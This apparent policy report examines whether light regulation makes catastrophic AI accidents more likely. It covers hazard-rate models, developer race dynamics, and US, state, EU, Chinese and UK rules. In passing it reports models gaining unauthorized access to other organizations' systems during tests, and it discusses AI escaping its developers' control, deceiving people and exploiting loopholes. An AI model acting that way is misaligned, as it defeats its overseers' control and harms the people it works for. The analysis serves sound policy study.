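# Deregulation and the risk of catastrophic accidents from advanced AI

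## What deregulation means and what counts as a catastrophic AI accident

Deregulation is the removal or weakening of rules that a government imposes on private firms. In AI policy, the word also covers decisions never to regulate, and it mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether light rules make a catastrophic accident with such models more likely. Some argue that they do, because competing developers will spend too little on safety unless someone makes them spend more. Others argue that light regulation is as safe or safer, because rules can be mistaken and can slow down the people who find and fix faults. A third view is that the number of rules matters less than which firms and stages of development they apply to, because a misplaced duty can do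 more harm than none.

Much of the argument draws on the history of other industries, where "deregulation" has covered two quite different things.

### Price controls and safety rules

The OECD policy paper *Regulatory Reform* (1996) defines deregulation as the "complete or partial elimination of regulation in a sector". It doesn't specify which kind of regulation. In *Regulation*, the economist Litan distinguishes economic regulation, which limits who may enter a business and what prices they may charge, from social regulation, which governs how any business carries out its activities. Safety rules are social regulation. Economic deregulation therefore means removing state control of prices, entry or ownership while safety rules stay in force. Safety deregulation means removing, weakening, delaying or not enforcing accident-prevention rules, or leaving them to firms.

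American airlines are the standard example of economic deregulation. For about four decades a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, set fares, awarded routes and decided how often airlines flew them. Continental Airlines spent eight years trying to get permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, then sued. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended these controls, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (Navasarkian, 2022) explains that the federal government kept regulating safety after the Act, including passenger safety, pilot certification and air traffic control. TR News (2018), a transport research magazine, ranks continued federal oversight of safety as the most important of the Act's safeguards.

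A US rule on chemical accidents is an example of safety deregulation. In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added new duties for plants that handle dangerous substances. Certain manufacturers would have to study safer technologies, and some plants that had audited themselves would have to use outside auditors. The duties were to start in 2021 or 2022. After a change of president, the agency postponed the amendments and then, in December 2019, rescinded many of them, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a legal briefing. The next administration restored many of the duties in 2024, with most compliance dates in May 2027, according to a later Mondaq briefing. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw or cut back much of the package again, and in August the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026),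 expected a final rule before the end of the year. By then the duty to use outside auditors had been adopted, rescinded and restored over nine years, but no plant had yet been required to comply with it.

Treating the removal of economic controls, such as those on fares, as equivalent to the removal of safety rules leads to misreading the evidence. Airline accidents fell in the decade after deregulation in 1978, but the safety rules were still in place, so the record cannot show what happens when a government lifts them. Moses and Savage (1988), in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, credit the fall largely to forty years of technical improvement and not to deregulation at all. Likewise, a disaster at a chemical plant with lax safety rules would not be an argument for bringing back fare controls.

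Economic and safety regulation overlap somewhat. Critics of the 1978 Act feared that price competition would squeeze profits until airlines skimped on maintenance and training, so an economic reform might still have affected safety indirectly. Licences can also serve either purpose. Litan gives the example of banking, where regulators once asked whether a town needed another bank, which protected existing banks from competition. They now ask only whether the applicant has enough capital and reputable owners, which protects customers from bad banks. This report treats a licence that depends on whether the applicant can operate safely as a safety rule, even though it controls entry.

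The United States has never had an agency that regulates AI developers' prices, as the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated airline fares. The dispute over AI deregulation is almost wholly about safety rules, many of which no legislature has yet passed. The term "deregulatory regime" is useful here because it can describe a country that has repealed nothing. It means a system of government that by default imposes few binding safety duties on AI developers and blocks or removes others.

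### The forms that safety deregulation takes

Repeal is the most visible form of deregulation, and the EPA's 2019 rescission is a clear example. Delaying a rule can have the same effect while the delay lasts and attract less attention, because the rule stays on the books.

Self-certification lets a firm declare its own compliance, and the chemical dispute is partly about whether to allow this. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* describes two options in the 2026 proposal. The first would drop outside audits. The second would require them only of plants with two or more reportable accidents within five years, and would end that requirement after ten years. The second option makes sense where small accidents give warning of large ones, but it would be little use against a hazard whose first accident is the catastrophe. The EPA defends the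 proposal by pointing out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 amendments. That is decent evidence that accidents can fall without compulsory outside audits, though it doesn't show how much they would have fallen with them.

Non-enforcement is harder to see, and a count of statutes would miss it, because the text of the law does not change. In 1978, Congress left the safety role of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) unchanged. Yet GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987), a statement from Congress's audit office, reported that the FAA had neither kept its safety standards current nor ensured through inspections that airlines followed them.

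Preemption occurs when a higher level of government bars lower levels from setting their own rules. Whether it weakens safety depends on what the higher government puts in their place. If Congress barred the states from regulating frontier developers and passed an equally strict law of its own, developers would face one set of duties instead of several. If Congress barred state regulation without replacing it, the state duties would all lapse. A state can also choose to defer to federal standards. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, a company may meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard if state officials have designated that standard as substantially equivalent or stricter.

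### What counts as a catastrophic accident

A catastrophic accident is unintended harm on a very large scale from developing or running an AI system. This excludes misuse, which is intentional, and everyday harm, which is smaller in scale.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Malicious use means using a system to cause harm on purpose, for instance to build a biological weapon. Accidents fall under malfunctions, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Some cases mix the two. For example, an attacker can plant hidden instructions on a website, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) may read them and act against its user. This is better classed as malicious use because the attacker meant harm,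 even though the user and the developer did not. The same weakness in the agent could also produce an accident.

Most AI malfunctions, such as invented legal precedents, faulty code and bad medical advice, hurt one person or one firm. A malfunction could become a catastrophe in two main ways. The first is an ordinary fault in a critical place. A few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and many other fields, so a fault in one model can affect every application built on it at once. An agent with authority over an electricity grid can also do damage before anyone steps in.

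The other is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system can undermine control, it tends to use that ability harmfully, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The harmful tendency can arise without malice on anyone's part. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training but differed from the one the researchers intended. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is, and some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible.

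For a legal yardstick there is SB 53 again. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the line for a catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, must contribute materially to the harm. The incident must involve one of three things:

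- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evasion of the control of the developer or user.

The law therefore covers misuse as well as accidents. Help with a weapon is typically misuse, while the other two items can describe accidents.

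The threshold of 50 people is a political choice. An earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. It is also low by the standards of this debate, since one airliner crash can exceed it. The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up case by case, so ten thousand pieces of bad medical advice could kill far more than 50 people without meeting the definition. The threshold works best as a minimum. Accidents above it include some that a state could recover from and some that nobody could, and a rule that prevents the first kind may do little about the second.

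### The hazard rate

Claims that a policy raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe need a measure of risk over time. The usual one is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Add up the hazard over a period and the result is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is then

P = 1 − exp(−H)

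where exp(−H) is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a simple case. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to H = 0.12, and P comes to about 11 percent. It falls slightly short of 12 percent because the later months count only if the earlier ones passed without a catastrophe.

A small monthly hazard adds up to a large probability if it persists. The same 1 percent a month for ten years gives H = 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent. When the probability is already high, halving the hazard reduces it by a smaller proportion. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H of about 1.39, and halving that H lowers the probability only to 50 percent, whereas halving the hazard in the one-year case lowers it from 11 percent to about 6 percent.

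Gan, an economist, breaks the hazard of frontier AI into parts:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × pace of capability growth) × exp(−S)

State hazard comes from the models already in use. It grows with their capability and accumulates month by month. Step hazard comes from training the next, stronger model, which may behave in ways its makers have never seen, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. The equation is a simplification meant to show which parts of the risk a rule can affect. The numbers Gan uses in it describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

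### Four routes from a rule to the risk

A rule can change the probability of catastrophe by affecting how fast AI capabilities grow, how much safety work developers do, which systems they release, and how soon someone catches a fault.

In Gan's model, slowing AI development reduces risk because safety research continues during the extra months, so developers know more when they reach each new level of capability. A slower developer still climbs the same steps, and its existing models stay in use for longer. If a speed limit also stopped safety research, it would leave the total step hazard unchanged and add to the state hazard, so the overall risk would rise.

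Safety work affects S directly, and its benefits last because what researchers learn about today's models also protects against later ones. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But the returns diminish. Gan assumes that a developer that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns only one and a half times as fast.

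Rules on release mainly affect state hazard. A regulator can keep a model off the market, or allow it but limit which systems it may connect to and what it may do without approval. But a company can still run an unreleased model internally, where an accident is possible, and training the model's successor carries step hazard whether or not the model is released.

Finding and repairing a fault early leaves less time for it to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a fault in a widely used system carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month. If the developer repairs it after one month, the total risk is about 1 percent. If the repair takes twelve months, the total risk is about 11 percent. Incident reports and outside audits can reduce risk by catching faults sooner, but only if the fault is detectable before it causes a catastrophe.

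One rule may reduce risk through some of these routes and increase it through others. For example, a long approval process can hold back a dangerous model but also take safety researchers away from their work to write the application.

Developers make most of these choices themselves when no rule binds them. They may accept more hazard than the public would, because a frontier developer that speeds up keeps much of the gain from arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. The rest is an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who decide to cause it, as when a factory's fumes harm its neighbours.

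AI developers are racing when they develop systems faster than they would jointly choose to, because each gains from being first. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

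## How advanced AI has been regulated since 2025

Where a frontier developer offers its models affects how many of these choices it makes alone. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, where no federal statute sets safety duties for them. Since January 2025, federal policy has moved from repealing an executive order to forcing a company to withdraw its best models. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a law with much larger fines.

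### Repeal and the campaign against state laws

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. The repeal removed less regulation than its prominence suggests. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, counts only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies in the Biden order. Neither gave an agency the power to stop a model's release.

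Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike the ban from a budget bill, and a second attempt, in the annual defense bill, also failed. In December Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

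An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to win in court to overturn one. But a lawsuit can weaken a law even without a judgment. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the developer xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. The Colorado Act mostly covered automated decisions in areas such as jobs and loans, so weakening it has little effect on the risk of catastrophic accidents.

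On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws and set a single national standard, "not fifty discordant ones" (quoted in Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*). The framework also called for protecting children, holding down electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). None of these would require frontier developers to prevent a catastrophe. Congress has not enacted the framework. If it had done so as written, the state frontier laws could have lapsed with little to replace them.

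### Voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

Federal policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials drafted an order for the government to review such models before release. Trump withdrew the draft on May 21, according to an opinion piece in American Courant. The version he signed on June 2 gives the government at most 30 days for its review. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

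That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme. Agencies build classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be used as authority for mandatory licensing.

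The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, warns that developers might not take part in the review, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift in federal attention from safety, such as whether a model's values match human ones, to security against cyberattacks. This shift seems the most important of these points for accidents, because strong hacking ability triggers a review, while a tendency to escape the developer's control may not if the model is mediocre at hacking.

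On June 12, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives the fullest account.

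The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat. It lifted the controls after nineteen days, on terms negotiated in private. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations.

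The legal basis for the action was shaky. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law "a strained fit" for it. A Biden-era rule might have provided a clearer basis. It would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the list of controlled exports, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, a year before the intervention.

On June 26, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without waiting for an order. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

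In early August the administration presented the finished review framework to the leading companies but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had defined neither phrase clearly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside it. During a review, a company would reportedly also have to limit its own employees' access to the model. If so, the framework restricts internal use, which many proposals for AI rules have missed. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

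### The White House Accord

Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, along with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

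The signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
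- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

As written, the Accord is broader than the June order. It covers training as well as release, and it directly addresses models that behave in unintended ways. But it carries no penalty for violations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Business Standard notes that the Accord sets no common testing method and appoints no government auditor. Nothing in the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so outsiders may have trouble telling whether a signatory has complied.

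The people involved disagreed about what they had signed up to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself. The text is compatible with both views, since it mentions that laws might one day codify the commitments. The next section considers whether such promises can slow a race between the companies that make them.

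### The state laws

The binding American rules on frontier AI safety come from three states. Dunne (2026) writes that these laws look deliberately coordinated, with each state adding to the laws passed before its own.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
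| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar duties to publish and report, with a new state oversight office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party |

As of December 2026, only California's law is binding. According to Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer in the world. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but analysts project that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

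The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet could train a model as capable as any on the market and face only the lighter duties.

None of the three laws lets a state decide that a model is too dangerous to release. They require developers to follow safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. According to the law firm Akerman, neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a company follows its framework. Illinois added audits to fill that gap. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show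 Your Work* (2026). Even in Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer meets its own standards, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

Penalties are also small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in that class. Companies probably face more pressure from their public promises, which employees, journalists and state officials can compare with their conduct. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, defends this approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but it does not settle what a state should do when a company discloses a danger and continues anyway.

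### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments from developers above the same 10^26 threshold. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No American law now explicitly gives an official that power, which would apply to stages before release that the June order barely covers.

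In exchange, the original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Trahan proposed to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under the original bill, Congress would set the maximum requirements as well as the minimum, so any mistake in the bill would apply nationwide until Congress amended it. Trahan's version would let states add duties that Congress had missed, though developers would still face some of the patchwork of state laws they complain about. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

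Other bills go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against its risks. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports these as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes there. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. In early December, AP found no consensus among lawmakers on what a final law should include, or on preemption.

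### Europe, China and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Their makers must assess and reduce the risks, test the models (including with simulated attacks), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

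The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Public law therefore gives the Commission the kind of power that the Commerce Department improvised in June. The Act is weaker than California's law in one respect. As UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* points out, it does not require developers to publish their safety protocols. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but it did not propose to move the starting date for general-purpose models.

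China regulates the public release of AI heavily. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, calls this a state veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The rules do not apply to systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. They regulate content much more strictly than what happens inside a developer's data centers, where an accident could also begin.

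The United Kingdom has relied on its existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. The institute can tell developers about faults it finds but has no power to block a model's release. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had published no bill by the end of 2025.

### Government and military use

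Most of these rules do not cover governments' own use of AI. The EU Act excludes systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A U.S. presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also directs them to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, steerable and controllable. No outside regulator checks whether the agencies comply.

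The exemption is a concern for anyone worried about accidents, because military and intelligence agencies are among the most likely to connect a model to weapons or critical networks. It also makes the government a customer of the companies it oversees. Anthropic had tried to keep limits on the military use of its Claude models, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes the suspicion that the June shutdown continued this feud and had little to do with the danger of the models. This cannot be settled from public evidence, because the government never published its reasons.

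### How far "deregulatory" fits

The federal government meets the first half of the definition of a deregulatory regime, since few safety duties bind developers by default. The administration has also tried to meet the second half, blocking or removing other duties, but has only partly succeeded. It repealed Biden's executive order on AI, but by December 2026 it had not blocked any of the three state laws on frontier AI.

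The Center for American Progress argues that the June interventions add up to a licensing system in effect, in which the government decides what standard a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It argues that no single step amounts to a license, but that a company that has watched the government switch off a rival's product will not treat the next request as optional. People who usually disagree with that think tank have reached the same view. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market institute, told Nolan that the emerging system looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime in practice.

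The argument against this reading is legal. The order disclaims licensing, and Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without a statute. The Congressional Research Service likewise sees the order as a continuation of voluntary oversight. But courts can intervene only if someone sues, and OpenAI instead complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6. Developers may not feel free to ignore the government even though it lacks clear authority to license models.

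*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and fixed timelines, from a reservation of discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. The federal system is so far much closer to the second. Calling it "licensing" is therefore generous, because an applicant for a license normally knows what it has to prove. This matters for accidents because a developer that does not know the standard cannot direct its safety work toward meeting it. It can instead try to stay on good terms with the White House and avoid bad publicity about hacking.

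Federal regulation since 2025 has probably been light, except that the government can unpredictably stop a release. For catastrophic accidents, it is closer to deregulation than the events of June suggest, because the known interventions concerned cyber misuse and public release, and no federal rule requires developers to make training or internal use safer. The period is also a poor test of deregulation, because American developers have worked under California's law and European duties, and they know what happened with Fable 5. A good safety record would therefore not prove that developers behave well without regulation, and a bad one would be hard to blame on the absence of federal rules alone.

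## The case that weak regulation makes a catastrophe more likely

The argument for binding safety rules does not need careless or wicked companies. Its holders think that sensible, well-informed developers would still take too much risk if only competition governed them. They rely on three premises:

1. A developer bears only part of the harm that its work could cause.
2. It gains from reaching each new level of capability before its rivals.
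3. It cannot end the race by slowing down alone.

If all three hold, developers without a common rule will take more risk than they would choose if they decided together. The public would choose even less risk than that.

The argument also assumes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this assumption from researchers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that nobody can fully specify by hand the objectives of a general-purpose system. A very capable system might therefore pursue goals that harm people, and a developer in a hurry has less time to discover the problem.

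### Three developers and a skipped test

Suppose three developers are each worth $100 billion. Any of them can release a model a month early by skipping some tests, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would wipe out all three companies and do another $1 trillion of harm to everyone else. A month's lead is worth $200 million to the developer that gains it, but $150 million of that is business the other two lose.

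The developer would gain $200 million by skipping the tests, against a 0.1 percent chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $100 million, so it skips them. The three companies together gain only $50 million, since the rest moves from one to another, and their combined expected loss is $300 million. The public's expected loss is a further $1 billion.

If all three skip the tests, none has an advantage over the others. Each gains $50 million but takes on $300 million of added risk, leaving it $250 million worse off than if all had tested. Yet none would benefit from being the only one to resume testing, because that would reduce its risk by $100 million but cost it $200 million in business.

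An agreement among the three companies would stop this race but would not fully protect the public. If the companies gained a combined $400 million in new business by skipping the tests, they would agree to skip them, and the public would still face its $1 billion loss.

### Why companies do not simply agree to slow down

Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* illustrates the commercial pressure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes with the example of OpenAI testing its next model for another six months while Anthropic or Google continues at full speed. Every company might prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be cautious alone. Safety would stop being a competitive disadvantage if the same rules applied to all of them.

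Many people inside the industry accept this. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Competitors that agree among themselves how fast each will develop its products may also break competition law, and a government rule avoids most of that problem. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that if Congress does not act, the states have a political opening and a moral duty to do so.

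Governments, like companies, can weaken safety measures to keep up with rivals. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. American politicians routinely cite China as the reason for light rules. Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, sees a similar pattern in the Chinese government, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 draft rules on generative AI but kept the strict controls on content. When one country loosens its rules, the other has a reason to do the same, and both become less safe.

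Giving up oversight makes strategic sense only if a technological lead lasts, if rules would seriously slow developers down, and if being ahead makes a country more secure. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead a country gains by giving up its safety rules may disappear within about a year. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, as environmental standards did in the car industry, and that being the first to build an uncontrollable system does not make a country more secure.

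Supporters of rapid AI development argue that democracies must build advanced AI first so that authoritarian governments do not set the terms. Abiri replies that others can steal or copy a model, so the first safe system would not stay the only one. Supporters also argue that safety researchers need the newest models to study, but Abiri points out that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still struggle to fix them. Research can also continue under rules. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists resumed recombinant DNA experiments under containment requirements that were stricter for more dangerous work.

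Some of this evidence can also be used against the case for regulation. If capabilities spread within months, a strict rule in one country will delay a dangerous system by only months unless foreign developers face a similar rule. Abiri's reasoning therefore supports an international agreement more strongly than a purely American law. The Asilomar scientists began with a voluntary moratorium, which weakens the claim that competitors cannot restrain themselves, though the scientists had no comparable commercial incentive. Abiri's claim that good rules slow development only a little is also in tension with the formal models of the race, in which going slower provides most of the safety.

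### From a race for inventions to a race with a shared disaster

Economists have modeled races between inventors since the 1970s. The best-known early application to AI is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the value of finishing first leads developers to sacrifice safety. The model is static, meaning each developer makes one decision and cannot react to its rivals. It also does not estimate how large the effect would be for today's companies.

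Gan quantifies the race using the hazard equation introduced earlier. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

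More research shortens the period only modestly, because computing power doubles every six months regardless of what developers choose. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the period from 18 months to only about 22. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard.

A racing developer accepts that month of delay only if its value is at least

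N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (the cost of getting paid later), κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's eventual value that goes to the winner. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With that κ, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of 33 percent.

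The first term is 0.75 percent, three times the discount rate r. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, so a month of delay must be three times as protective before the developer will wait. The second term, 7.5 percent, comes from the fear of losing the market. Together they set a threshold of about 8.3 percent. If all three developers slow down together under a common rule, none falls behind the others and the industry counts the whole danger, so the threshold is r, or 0.25 percent. Racing developers therefore reject many months of delay that would leave all of them better off.

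The table gives the results when every developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety.

| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, being early does not help win the market | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
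| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan's common rule is the one that would be best for the companies, so they could want a rule even if they were entirely selfish. Because it leaves out harm to everyone else, a government that cared about the public would have reason to be stricter.

But a research share of 0.06 percent is closer to a ban than to a speed limit. The takeoff still finishes in under six years because computing power has grown almost 2,900-fold by month 69, so 0.06 percent of it is more than a developer's entire stock at the start. Gan lists the fixed growth of computing power among the model's limits, and it matters a great deal here because investors might not keep buying chips at that rate for companies that have nearly stopped improving their products. The row with a 12-month limit is a better guide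 to what a legislature might pass, and it shows the probability falling from 75 to 47 percent.

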